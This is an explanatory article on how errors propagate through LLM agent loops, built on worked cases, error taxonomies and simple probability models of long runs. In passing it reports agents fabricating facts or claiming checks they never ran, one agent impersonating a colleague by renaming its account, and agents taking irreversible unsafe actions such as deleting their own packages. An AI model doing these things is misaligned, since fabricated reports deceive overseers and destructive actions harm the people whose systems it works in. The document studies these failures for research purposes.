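# Error propagation in the loop of LLM agents, and when reflection corrects or repeats earlier errors

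## What are the phases of an agent's loop, and what does it mean for an error to propagate?

An LLM agent uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, to work on a task by taking actions and reading their results. For example, it may run a command, read the output and use it to choose the next command. It can repeat this loop for dozens or hundreds of turns without anyone checking its work in between. People use such agents to repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data. Each turn builds on the earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can affect everything after it. Researchers call this error propagation. Many agents also reflect, which means that at some point in the loop they review their own work and may revise it. Reflection can catch an early mistake or carry it further.

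### The loop and its phases

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that builds the model's input, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. The *context* is what the model reads before it produces its next output. In a simple agent, the context holds the task description followed by the record of the run so far. One turn of the loop is a *step*, and the full record of a run's steps is its *trajectory*.

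Most agents today build a step out of a thought, an action and an observation, a pattern that goes back to a prompting method called ReAct. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the context at step t as

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation from the environment and each a is an action. They then allowed the model a further kind of action, a passage of free text, which they named a thought. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thoughtₜ). This is why thoughts are useful: a plan that the model writes at step 1 is still there to guide step 8. A false statement from step 1 is still there too, in the same stretch of text as the true ones.

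Yao and colleagues hoped that frequent contact with the environment would stop errors from spreading through a chain of reasoning, but their results only partly support this. They tested ReAct with Google's PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the same model reasoned in text without taking any action, and read 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain-of-thought. The 47% includes runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful.

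Researchers dispute how much interleaving reasoning and acting itself contributes to ReAct's performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes that performance, on tasks such as the household-chore text game AlfWorld, to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task. The format is still in use, and studies of agent errors mostly assume it.

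The loop has four phases: perceiving, planning, acting and reflecting. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, write most of it down as a control loop. The agent perceives an observation Oₜ, which covers only part of the true state of the environment. It then updates its memory:

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁),

where μ is whatever rule the design uses for updating, Zₜ₋₁ is the thought from the previous step and Eₜ₋₁ is the feedback on the previous action. From memory and observation the model produces a new thought, from thought and memory it produces an action, and the environment responds. The equation already contains a path for errors, since the agent's own last thought enters memory alongside the new observation, and nothing in the formula marks which of the two the model made up. Reflection has no equation of its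 own in this scheme. Arunkumar and colleagues place it beside planning, as a way for agents to criticise and refine their plans before they act.

The phases are roles, and one call to the model often performs several of them. Wang and colleagues give the same caution about their own, finer scheme of eight phases. In a sample run that Google hosts of Terminus 2, a harness for command-line tasks, the prompt asks the model for a single reply with three fields. Under "analysis", the model describes what the terminal shows, what it has accomplished and what remains. Under "plan", it states which commands it will run and what it expects from each, and under "commands" it gives the keystrokes. The model therefore perceives, reflects, plans and acts in one call. An error in the analysis is already in the model's context, a few lines up, when it writes the plan.

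The harness also affects what an error can reach. According to Google's *Test Data* page, the sample run came from Harbor, the open-source framework that includes Terminus 2. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2* documentation page, the harness types the keystrokes into a terminal session and can stop the run after a set number of turns. When context space runs low, it replaces the middle of the conversation with a summary and some questions and answers about what the summary left out. If the summary repeats a false belief, the agent may no longer have the original terminal output to check it against.

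### A run that went wrong at step 2

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that automatic tests score by the final state of the computer. One of their cases shows propagation unusually clearly. The agent, GPT-5 (an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones) running under Terminus 2, had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose changes the program git tracks.

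At step 2 the agent noted that it was in the folder `/app` and planned to find the repository and move into it before building anything. Its command searched for the repository and passed the result to `cd`, which changes the current folder. The move failed without printing anything. A successful `cd` also prints nothing, so the agent read the empty output as success. At step 6 it ran commands to set up a git branch, which also printed nothing. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page of the site in `/app`, the wrong folder, without seeing an error message. At step 23 it judged the site complete, ran `git add -A` to prepare the files for saving, and got an error that the folder was not a git repository.

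At step 2, the agent's command printed nothing, and the empty output passed accurately from acting to perceiving. The error arose when the agent took "no output" to mean "we are in the repository". It then planned as if that false location were a fact, and its plans (make a branch, write the pages, save them) would have been sensible in the right folder. The resulting commands were well-formed, and most of them worked, because nothing forbids writing a web page in `/app`. Because the files did exist, the agent then perceived a series of apparent successes.

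A reflection step could have caught the error at several points. Directly after step 2, the command `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have revealed it in one step. At step 6, the lack of output was a reason for suspicion, because git normally prints a line when it creates a branch and an error when it is run outside a repository. The published figure does not explain the missing output and may abridge what the terminal returned. Nothing in the visible output between steps 7 and 22 gave a reason to check, though a routine check would have worked just as well. By step 23, git's message had made a check unavoidable, after sixteen steps of work in the wrong folder.

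The agent may even have had the answer in its context. In the sample run that Google hosts, each piece of terminal output begins with the shell prompt, which includes the current folder. If the GPT-5 run used the same format, every observation from step 3 onward included the true location. The figure in Zhao and colleagues' case study does not show whether the run used this format.

### Names for what went wrong

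Research groups have come to use roughly the same terms for such runs. In the table, a "belief" means only a statement that the agent treats as true in later steps.

| Term | Meaning | In the silent `cd` run |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A wrong belief, plan or action during a run | The belief that the agent is inside the repository |
| Failure | A run that does not solve its task | The run as a whole |
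| First mistake | The earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point | Step 2, or slightly later on a strict reading |
| Decisive error | The error that, looking back, determined that the run failed | Step 2 |
| Root error | A newly made error | Reading the empty output as success |
| Inherited error | A consequence of an earlier error | Each page that the agent wrote in `/app` |
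| Lock-in | The step after which the annotators observed no successful recovery | Step 6 |
| Recovery | Solving the task in spite of an earlier mistake | None |

The first mistake and the decisive error are easy to confuse, but annotators look for the first by working forward from the start of a run and for the second by looking back from its end. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. By this rule the bare `cd` command is hard to fault, since the agent could not know that it would fail. The error is carrying on without a check, which an annotator might reasonably place at step 3 or later. Zhao and colleagues labelled the decisive error with the whole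 trajectory in view, and chose step 2 because every later action extended it. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators likewise saw the final outcome and looked for the earliest step that directly caused it. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation that led to each failure, and in 37 of 88 runs they placed it before the step that other annotators had marked as decisive.

Telling root errors from inherited ones also takes judgement. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to do this and to name the earlier step that caused each inherited error. A second model's judgements agreed with the first's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That seems good enough for identifying broad patterns but rather weak for classifying any single step.

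Zhao and colleagues say they call an error unrecoverable only because they saw no recovery from it, so lock-in doesn't show that recovery was impossible. In the `cd` run, the agent had four steps between the decisive error and lock-in, and another 17 passed before the first visible sign. Zhao and colleagues picked this case because the delay is especially long; across their data, the first sign typically came about ten steps after the decisive error. Rahman and colleagues score recovery by the final outcome, so by their measure an agent that noticed the wrong folder at step 23 and then ran out of turns would not have recovered.

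In these terms, an error propagates when a later step uses what the erroneous step produced. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents this as a graph that links the steps that produce information to the steps that use it, and marks whether each step introduces, passes on, transforms or corrects a deviation. The `cd` error, for example, changed from a false belief in the context into misplaced files on the disk. The method extracts loops in which an agent keeps attempting the same unsolved problem separately, since these attempts need not follow such a chain of information.

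Once an error has led an agent to change its environment, correcting the agent's context doesn't undo that change. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Removing the false belief from its context would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have the wrong name.

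### What a reflection step can do with an error

A reflection step that follows an error can have three outcomes. The agent may correct the error, as it would have if it had doubted the empty output at step 3, run `pwd` and changed folder. The reflection may also leave the error alone. If the agent had proofread its pages at step 15 and fixed a broken link, the check would have been sound, but the folder would still have been wrong. Finally, the agent may accept the error as a premise and build on it. Its thought at step 23 comes close to this, since it judged the work complete and moved on to saving it, assuming the files were inside a repository.

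This last outcome can leave the agent worse off than no reflection, because the new assessment adds another statement to the context that supports the old mistake. If the agent's prompt matched the one in the sample run, the agent already had a chance to reflect at every step, because that prompt requires an analysis of the current state in every reply.

The effect of reflection depends a good deal on what information the agent has. *Unaided reflection* uses only what is already in the context, as when an agent rereads its earlier thoughts and considers whether the plan still makes sense. *Grounded reflection* uses new evidence, such as a test result, a tool's output or a fresh observation. In this run, the output of one `pwd` would have been enough.

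## In which phase do errors begin?

In the `cd` run, the trouble began when the agent took an empty output as a sign of success. Three studies from 2026 looked for where failures began in many more runs. They broadly agree that failures start early, and that wrong beliefs and decisions start more of them than badly written commands do. They agree much less on whether such a belief counts as an error of perceiving, planning or acting. Much of that disagreement seems to come from differences in how the groups defined their categories and which tasks they chose.

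### How the three studies worked

All three groups worked from complete records of agent runs and marked the step where each run went wrong.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,518, solved and failed | 1,184 failed | 95 failed |
| Tasks | Terminal tasks (1,851 runs), bug fixing (565), biological data analysis (102) | Terminal tasks | Mostly question answering |
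| Agents | Single agents | Single agents | Teams of agents |
| Step marked | First mistake | Decisive error | Earliest fault that led to the failure |
| Who labelled | Two people found the first mistakes; a language model sorted all mistakes by type | A language model drafted the labels; two people finalised them | A language model alone |
| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) | 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake, 0.73 on which step | 0.83 on the cause, at least 0.94 on the timing | Not measured |

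In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people decided which steps were wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and bug-fixing runs into 88 categories, which the researchers had grouped into ten families. A second model agreed with Gemini reasonably well on the family (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact category (0.30). The family figures therefore seem usable, but the figures for single categories are too unreliable to use.

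Zhao and colleagues compared seven models, each under three harnesses, on the same 89 tasks. They report the highest annotator agreement of the three studies. However, both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which may have raised their agreement.

Wang and colleagues had Claude follow a written protocol to fill in 38 fields about each run. They did not compare its labels with those of people using the same protocol. They say a human check might well change some of the error-type labels, which were the hardest part of the protocol.

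The two larger studies, by Zhao and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, both drew on a public collection of runs that Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) assembled in *CodeTracer*. Zhao and colleagues took 71% of their runs from it. Because the two samples may share many runs, any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be. Most of the runs also come from older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

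### How early the first error comes

In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. Rahman and colleagues found similar positions for failed terminal tasks in TRAVERSE, the benchmark they built from their data, where the median first mistake came at step 7 and the median run lasted 24 steps. Wang and colleagues placed the origin even earlier, at a median of 18% of the way through a run.

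In bug fixing, by contrast, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median failed run lasted only 23 steps. This is probably because an agent fixing a bug usually reads a lot of code before editing any, and Rahman and colleagues don't count reading as a mistake, since it doesn't commit the agent to anything. In a terminal task, the agent often has to install or configure something in its first few steps, so it can go wrong sooner.

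The type of error also changes during a run in a way that fits this explanation. In Li and colleagues' collection, errors in setting up the environment and installing dependencies came early, while edits in the wrong place, wrong hypotheses about a bug and misread test results dominated the later stages. Rahman and colleagues found that errors about tools and the environment fell from 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run to about 3% in the last.

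In about 43% of the failed runs in the study by Rahman and colleagues, the annotators found no first mistake. The share was 50% in bug fixing, 43% in terminal tasks and 28% in data analysis. Rahman and colleagues attribute these failures to several weak decisions that built up gradually, but the annotators may have missed a first mistake in some of the runs. Any claim about which phase failures start in excludes these runs.

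### What kind of error comes first

Zhao and colleagues sorted decisive errors by what triggered them. The most common trigger was a false premise (30.7%), where the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment. Others were gaps in the agent's knowledge (24.0%), neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%), misreading output (4.4%), ignoring signals (4.1%), and acting before a basic check (3.7%). In most of the remaining runs, the agent chose a reasonable strategy but could not carry it out (8.8%), or something outside its control blocked it (8.8%).

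False premises, neglected requirements, misreadings, ignored signals and premature actions are classed as *epistemic* errors, meaning that the information needed to avoid them was available. They made up 57.9% of decisive errors. The share ranged from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and harness, so the pattern doesn't depend on one weak model.

The information needed to correct an error may already be in the agent's context, or it may exist only in the environment. When the agent has neglected a requirement, rereading the task could reveal the problem. Correcting a false premise may instead require a fact that the agent can find only by running a command. Unaided reflection might correct the first kind of error, but it can do little about the second except prompt the agent to look for the missing fact.

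Wang and colleagues found a similar mix in their teams of agents. Of the 95 failures, 42% began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. Another 26% began with a fabrication, in which an agent stated a fact or reported a check without any basis, and 11% began with a misread or dropped observation. Most of the others began with garbled messages between agents, faulty tool interfaces or a defective task description.

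They also recorded the phase in which each failure began. Failures began during planning in 24 runs, while carrying out an action in 34, while reading a result in 10, and during checking or recovery, which is roughly what reflection covers, in 13. Another 13 began before the loop was properly under way, mostly because a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task. The last one began when an agent handed over its result.

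In these figures, failures seem to start most often during acting, but in 26 of those 34 runs the first thing to go wrong was the agent's own set of facts and plans. For example, some agents called a tool with a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` instead of a real key, and the tool reported success, so the error in acting left them with a false belief that the call had worked.

The mix also depends heavily on how the team works. Fabrications started 39% of failures in CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a group of named experts, and 7% in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that use a web browser, files and a terminal. The overall figure of 26% mostly reflects CaptainAgent, because the sample contains 59 CaptainAgent runs and 29 Magentic-One runs.

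Rahman and colleagues counted every mistake in a run, including those that followed from earlier ones. Action errors, such as rejected commands and repeated attempts, were the most common, at 45% of the total. Planning errors made up 24% and reasoning errors 11%. Rahman and colleagues argue that most action errors result from earlier mistakes, because the judge classed only 35% of them as root errors, compared with 46% of planning errors and 69% of reasoning errors.

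This argument has two weaknesses. First, the action family is so large that 35% of it is still about 1,100 root errors, only slightly fewer than planning (about 770) and reasoning (about 520) combined. Second, the agents' thoughts are missing from runs under OpenHands, one of the harnesses in the bug-fixing data. A judge reading those runs can see a faulty command but not the belief behind it, and so may have classified some errors of belief as action errors.

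The first mistakes are better evidence of where errors begin. In the 1,122 runs that contained a mistake, the first one was an error of reasoning or planning 46% of the time and an action error 24% of the time. About three in ten of these runs still solved their task, so the figures describe how agents first go wrong in both successful and failed runs.

### Why the same error can count as perception or planning

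Zhao and colleagues describe a case that shows how hard it can be to assign an error to a phase. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create the folder `/srv/shared` and set access rules for it. It tried `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, which uses the program `sudo` to create the folder with administrator privileges. The terminal returned `sudo: not found`, which means only that the program was missing, but the agent wrote that it didn't seem to have administrator privileges.

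At step 2 the agent ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same message about `sudo`. A shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeded, so the message implied that the folder now existed. At step 3 the agent still said it lacked permission to create the folder and moved its work elsewhere, eventually building everything in its home directory. The final listing shows `root`, the administrator account, as the owner, which suggests that the agent had full rights all along and never needed `sudo`.

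Zhao and colleagues labelled this a false premise because the agent assumed it lacked access and never checked. Their definition of output misreading (misinterpreting command output or an error message) fits equally well. The agent's later plans were sensible for someone without access, but an annotator who looked only at step 3 might call the move to another folder a planning error.

Other research groups would classify the error differently. *TRAIL* (2025) counts a misinterpreted tool output as a reasoning error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action, with no category for perception.

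| Scheme | Where the `sudo` error could go |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | False premise (their choice) or output misreading |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reasoning ("false assumption"), perception ("misread observation") or tools and environment ("wrong env assumption") |
| Wang and colleagues | Misread observation or wrong decision |
| *TRAIL* | Reasoning |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Reasoning |

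The share of errors attributed to perception can depend heavily on how the term is defined. Perception accounts for 4.4% of the decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues recorded if it covers only misread output, and 39% if it also covers ignored signals and every false premise. The true figure presumably lies in between, because some false premises come from misreading a result and others from never looking at one.

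Rahman and colleagues report the lowest figure for perception, 1.5% of all mistakes. This is probably partly because they count something as an error only if it commits the agent to something. Under this rule, an agent that misreads a message makes an error only when it acts on the misreading, and the judge may then classify the error as one of action or reasoning. They also did not test agents that work from images, so the low figure is weak evidence of how often an agent misreads a screen.

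*AgentRx* (2026) uses a checklist to try to make such choices more consistent. Before a judge assigns a category to a failing step, it must answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it can pinpoint the exact claim the agent invented or name a specific piece of missing information. This should help judges who use the same checklist agree with one another, but it would not make their counts comparable with those of a group that used different categories.

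### A benchmark where planning was rarely the problem

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSEYARENA*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about planning. They read 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found an inability to plan in only 2, poor exploration in 38, memory problems in 27, and repetition of invalid actions in 13. The counts add up to more than 47 because one run could have several of these problems.

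The tasks explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues built environments with hidden rules that the agent has to discover by experiment. In one of them, the agent has to turn on every light in a network where flipping one switch can change other lights according to hidden logical rules. After each action, it sees only which lights are on, and it has up to 200 steps. An agent that doesn't experiment well will fail however good its plans are. In most terminal tasks, by contrast, the agent can look up much of what it needs with a command.

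Xu and colleagues also tested this by telling the models the rules of the lights task. The strongest models then solved nearly all of it, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 44% of attempts without the rules. This supports the claim that discovering the rules was the main difficulty in that environment. It is stronger evidence than the hand count because it measures the effect of changing the task and doesn't depend on how an annotator labelled a run.

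Much of the remaining difference between the studies comes from how they define their categories. Xu and colleagues describe poor exploration as settling on a weak strategy too soon, without testing alternatives systematically. The judge in the study by Rahman and colleagues could have labelled the same behaviour a "flawed strategy", which counts as a planning error, or an "unjustified leap", which counts as a reasoning error. Zhao and colleagues might have called it a false premise. Xu and colleagues use "planning inability" more narrowly, for the failure to form any high-level plan, so it is less surprising that they rarely found it.

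The gap in memory errors is just as wide. Xu and colleagues found memory problems in 57% of the failed runs they read, while memory errors make up 1.2% of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified. Some of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of runs and the second a share of mistakes, but the prompts probably account for more of it. To save space, Xu and colleagues kept the agent's past actions and the feedback on them in the prompt but removed its earlier reasoning. If the agent worked out a hidden rule at step 20, it had to work it out again from the raw record at step 21. Some of these failures may therefore be due more to that prompt than to the model.

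The count also records which problems were present in a run, but not which came first. It shows that poor exploration played a part in 38 failures, but not whether it started them.

### Reflection as a source of errors

In the counts so far, reflection mostly either catches errors or misses them. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as a source of errors. Its AgentErrorTaxonomy sorts errors by the part of the agent that produced them: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. The released dataset, AgentErrorBench, contains failed runs from AlfWorld, the shopping simulation WebShop and the question-answering benchmark GAIA, annotated with this taxonomy. Under a scheme like this, an agent that looks back on a failed search and wrongly concludes that the item doesn't exist has made a new error, as well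 as missing an old one.

Other studies provide some evidence on how often this happens. Rahman and colleagues use a family of errors called metacognition, which includes cases where an agent misjudges its own progress or recognises trouble without changing its approach. This family accounts for 4.3% of all errors, and testing and verification errors account for another 2.6%. The judge classed only 19% of the metacognition errors as root errors, the lowest share of any family. Together, the two families contributed roughly 130 of about 3,160 root errors, or 4%.

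Wang and colleagues found a higher share, with 13 of 95 failures (14%) beginning in checking or recovery. Their sample is small and the phases don't match the families exactly, so the difference may not mean much. Both results suggest that a minority of failures begin in reflection.

That conclusion needs some caution, because an agent that fails to reflect when it should leaves no faulty reflection to label. Rahman and colleagues defined categories for a lack of reflection and for overconfidence before they began, but their judge never used either. It seems more likely that the judge missed these problems than that they are rare. Its job was to classify steps already marked as wrong, so it probably described what the agent did there, such as repeating a failed command, rather than what the agent left out.

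A faulty check late in a run can also obscure where the error began. Wang and colleagues labelled the visible symptoms of each failure using an existing list of failure modes for multi-agent systems, and 44 runs received the label "incorrect verification". They traced 16 of these failures to a wrong decision, 16 to a fabrication, 6 to a corrupted handoff between agents, 4 to a misread observation and 2 to a defective task description. In these runs a verifier had approved something wrong, but it would have needed to check different things depending on how the error began, such as the source of a claimed fact for a fabrication, or whether the team was working on the right task for a corrupted handoff.

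### How far the labels can be trusted

All of these figures depend on whether someone picked the right step. Annotators who follow the same instructions agree fairly well. Rahman and colleagues had people look for the first mistake, and their agreement on the step had a kappa of 0.73. Li and colleagues had people trace each failure backward from the failing test, and also got 0.73 on a sample labelled by two people.

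Annotators with different instructions could still pick different steps as the point where the same run went wrong, even if they all followed their instructions perfectly. *Aegis* (2025), for instance, defines a failure as the first subtask that the agent didn't complete successfully, and excludes errors that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the outcome.

Wang and colleagues measured such a difference. Most of their runs came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Human annotators labeled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude annotated 88 of these runs without using the labels, and Wang and colleagues compared its annotations with the human labels.

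The two steps were identical in 40 runs. Claude's origin was earlier in 37, by a median of 3 steps, and later in 11. The two were at most one step apart in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the long Magentic-One runs. The Magentic-One result is arguably better, because steps are less likely to be that close by chance in a longer run. Two steps picked at random would be at most one step apart about 9% of the time in a run of 33 steps, the Magentic-One median, and about 30% of the time in a run of 9 steps, the CaptainAgent median.

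In most of the 37 runs with an earlier origin, a plan or a list of facts already contained the false assumption, and an agent acted on it at the decisive step. These origins therefore don't show that the human labels are wrong. But an annotator will tend to record the same failure as an acting error when marking the decisive step and as a planning error when marking the origin.

Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human label did. They concluded that in most of these runs, the label marked a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different, uncorrected error then led to the failure.

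They also searched the text of all 184 runs and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had ended in a crash. These crashes had little to do with judgement: the model provider's content filter rejected a request that the orchestrator made while reviewing the team's progress. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, in the other 21.

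Those 21 labels may be right, because the web-browsing agent may well have made a serious mistake before the crash. Wang and colleagues trace none of the sampled failures to the crash itself in their table of origins, although more than half of the Magentic-One runs in that sample ended with an answer from the harness. But the labels are still doubtful, because the decisive step is supposed to be the one whose correction would have avoided the failure, and in these runs nobody can tell whether a better step by the web-browsing agent would have kept the filter from ending the run.

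## How does one wrong step make later steps wrong?

Within a run, a model works only from the context that the harness gives it on each call, and its actions affect only the environment's current state. An error at step 2 can therefore influence step 20 only if a carrier preserves it: text in the context, part of a plan, a stored note, or a change to the environment.

### What carries an error forward

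The simplest way for an error to affect later steps is through the text in the agent's context. In the silent `cd` run, the agent's mistaken assumption that it had reached the repository stayed in the context, and each later step relied on it. Mistakes in the context may also make further mistakes more likely even when none follows logically from the earlier ones, because language models learn to continue text in the manner in which it began. Separate experiments, described below, have tested each effect.

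An agent tends to treat its plan as a list of things to do rather than a claim that might be false, so one wrong assumption in the plan can affect several actions without being restated. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop.

Stored notes include the summaries that replace old parts of a conversation, the fact sheets some agents keep, and the messages agents send each other. A note usually keeps a conclusion and drops the evidence for it. Some CaptainAgent managers passed on garbled tasks, and these messages carried the error forward because the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question. Some designs also keep notes from one attempt at a task to the next.

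An error stays in the environment even if the agent forgets it, as with the misplaced web pages in `/app`. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75% of which were irreversible. In one case, the agent deleted the packages installed in its own environment, so any later command that needs them will fail.

An error usually spreads through more than one kind of state, such as an agent's own knowledge or the messages between agents. Wang and colleagues found that the wrong information stayed in one kind of state in only 10 of 95 runs, while it crossed two kinds in 42 runs and at least three in 43. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and one of them then acted on it. The wrong information was reused a median of 5 times (range 2 to 8) between the origin of the error and its visible symptom. The sample provides little evidence about errors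 that spread through the outside world, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or third-party system.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many steps passed between an error and the point where the agents gave a wrong final output or the run ended. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the median was 5.5 steps, but a few errors took much longer, up to 126 steps, which raised the mean to 17.9. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps, wrong decisions 6 and fabrications 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that a team of agents usually accepts and reports a fabricated fact within a few turns, but carries a misread observation further before the mistake shows.

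This ordering is weak evidence because there were only 10 misread observations, and about 23 of the 25 fabrications came from CaptainAgent, whose median run lasts 9 steps. Errors of all kinds surfaced after a median of 5 steps in CaptainAgent runs and 18 in Magentic-One runs. Fabrications may have surfaced quickly mainly because they happened in short runs.

### If every step had the same chance of going wrong

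The simplest mathematical model of a long run assumes that each step goes wrong with the same probability e, whatever happened before it, and that a single error ruins the run. A run of T steps then has the following chance of success:

success = (1 − e)ᵀ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this model as an illustration and turn it around to find how long a task an agent can manage. The chance of success falls to a chosen level s after about

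H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

steps. With an error rate of 3%, the chance of success drops to one half after about 23 steps. With an error rate of 1%, that takes about 69 steps. People often cite this model as a reason for pessimism about long tasks, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it also works in the other direction, because a small gain in accuracy per step buys a much longer task.

The step labels from Rahman and colleagues allow the model to be compared with real runs. In bug-fixing tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, and the average run lasted 28 steps. Under the model, with e = 0.03 and T = 28, about 43% of these runs (0.97²⁸) would contain no error, and only those runs would succeed.

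The agents solved 72% of the bug-fixing tasks in which they made a mistake. The published counts imply that they solved about 75% of all bug-fixing tasks, far more than 43%. Agents often have time to fix an error made in the middle of a run, and some errors don't affect the result. The assumption that one error ruins the run is more accurate for terminal tasks, where agents solved only 19% of the tasks in which they made a mistake.

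The formula also wrongly implies that every failed run contains an error, but annotators found no first mistake in half of the failed bug-fixing runs. Multiplying error rates per step therefore gives a poor estimate of how often agents succeed. It also isn't a reliable way to estimate how often they avoid errors altogether, because that would require errors to be independent of one another, and the same labels show that they are not.

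### If a wrong step makes the next one more likely to be wrong

Rahman and colleagues found that in bug fixing, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. A wrong step was therefore 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one.

A slightly richer model can use these rates. Suppose that each step is in one of two states, correct or wrong, and that the state of the next step depends only on the state of the current one. Mathematicians call this a two-state Markov chain. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, b the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one, and w the share of wrong steps in the long run. Wrong steps come from two places. A share w of all steps are wrong, and a fraction b of these lead to another wrong step. The remaining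 1 − w are correct, and a fraction a of these lead to a wrong step. In the long run the share must stay the same from one step to the next, so

w = w·b + (1 − w)·a,

which gives

w = a / (1 − b + a).

For bug fixing, the share of wrong steps is w = 0.030 / (1 − 0.404 + 0.030), or about 5%. For terminal tasks, it is w = 0.053 / (1 − 0.581 + 0.053), or about 11%. If a wrong step had no effect on the next one, the shares would be 3.0% and 5.3%, so the tendency of errors to follow one another roughly doubles the number of wrong steps in terminal tasks.

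The table compares the chain with the labelled runs. The predicted shares of error-free runs are for runs of 28 steps in bug fixing and 33 in terminal tasks, the average lengths that Rahman and colleagues report.

| | Bug fixing | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of wrong steps, chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
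| Share of wrong steps, actual | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs with no wrong step, chain | 43% | 17% |
| Runs with no wrong step, actual | 54% | 55% |

The rates a and b come from the same labelled steps, so the chain has to reproduce roughly the right share of wrong steps, and the close match doesn't confirm the model. The number of runs with no wrong step is a better test, and the chain fails it, especially in terminal tasks. Differences in run length can't explain much of the gap. For the chain to leave 55% of terminal runs free of error, a typical run would have to last about 11 steps, but the median terminal run in TRAVERSE lasts about 25.

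Real errors are evidently concentrated in fewer runs than the chain predicts. Many terminal runs contain no wrong steps, and those with at least one average 7.5 wrong steps, while the chain predicts about four.

The effect of an error also fades too quickly in the chain. Each further step multiplies the extra risk left by an error by b − a, which is 0.37 in bug fixing and 0.53 in terminal tasks. Five steps after an error, a terminal agent in this model would have a 15% chance of making another, only slightly above the long-run average of 11%, and after ten steps the difference would be almost gone. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that the first visible sign of trouble typically came about ten steps after the decisive error. The model can't describe an agent that works in the wrong folder for sixteen steps, because it bases the risk of error at each step only on the step before.

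### What the step-to-step rates leave open

The effect of one wrong step on the next may explain part of the jump from 3.0% to 40.4%, but differences between tasks can produce the same pattern even when steps don't influence each other.

Suppose that an agent gets 1% of the steps wrong in nine out of ten tasks and half of the steps wrong in the tenth, which is much harder, and that no step affects any other. If all the steps are pooled, about 3.6% of the steps after a correct step are wrong, compared with about 43% of those after a wrong step. The rates differ because a wrong step is a sign that the agent is in a hard task, where the next step is also likely to be wrong. These figures are close to the real ones for bug fixing.

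The large number of error-free runs fits both this explanation and a causal one. If a first mistake raised the risk of error for the rest of the run, not just the next step, many runs would still be clean and a smaller number would have many errors. Counting labelled steps can't distinguish the two explanations. Comparing runs of the same task by the same model would help, because it would hold difficulty constant, but the published rates pool many tasks and models.

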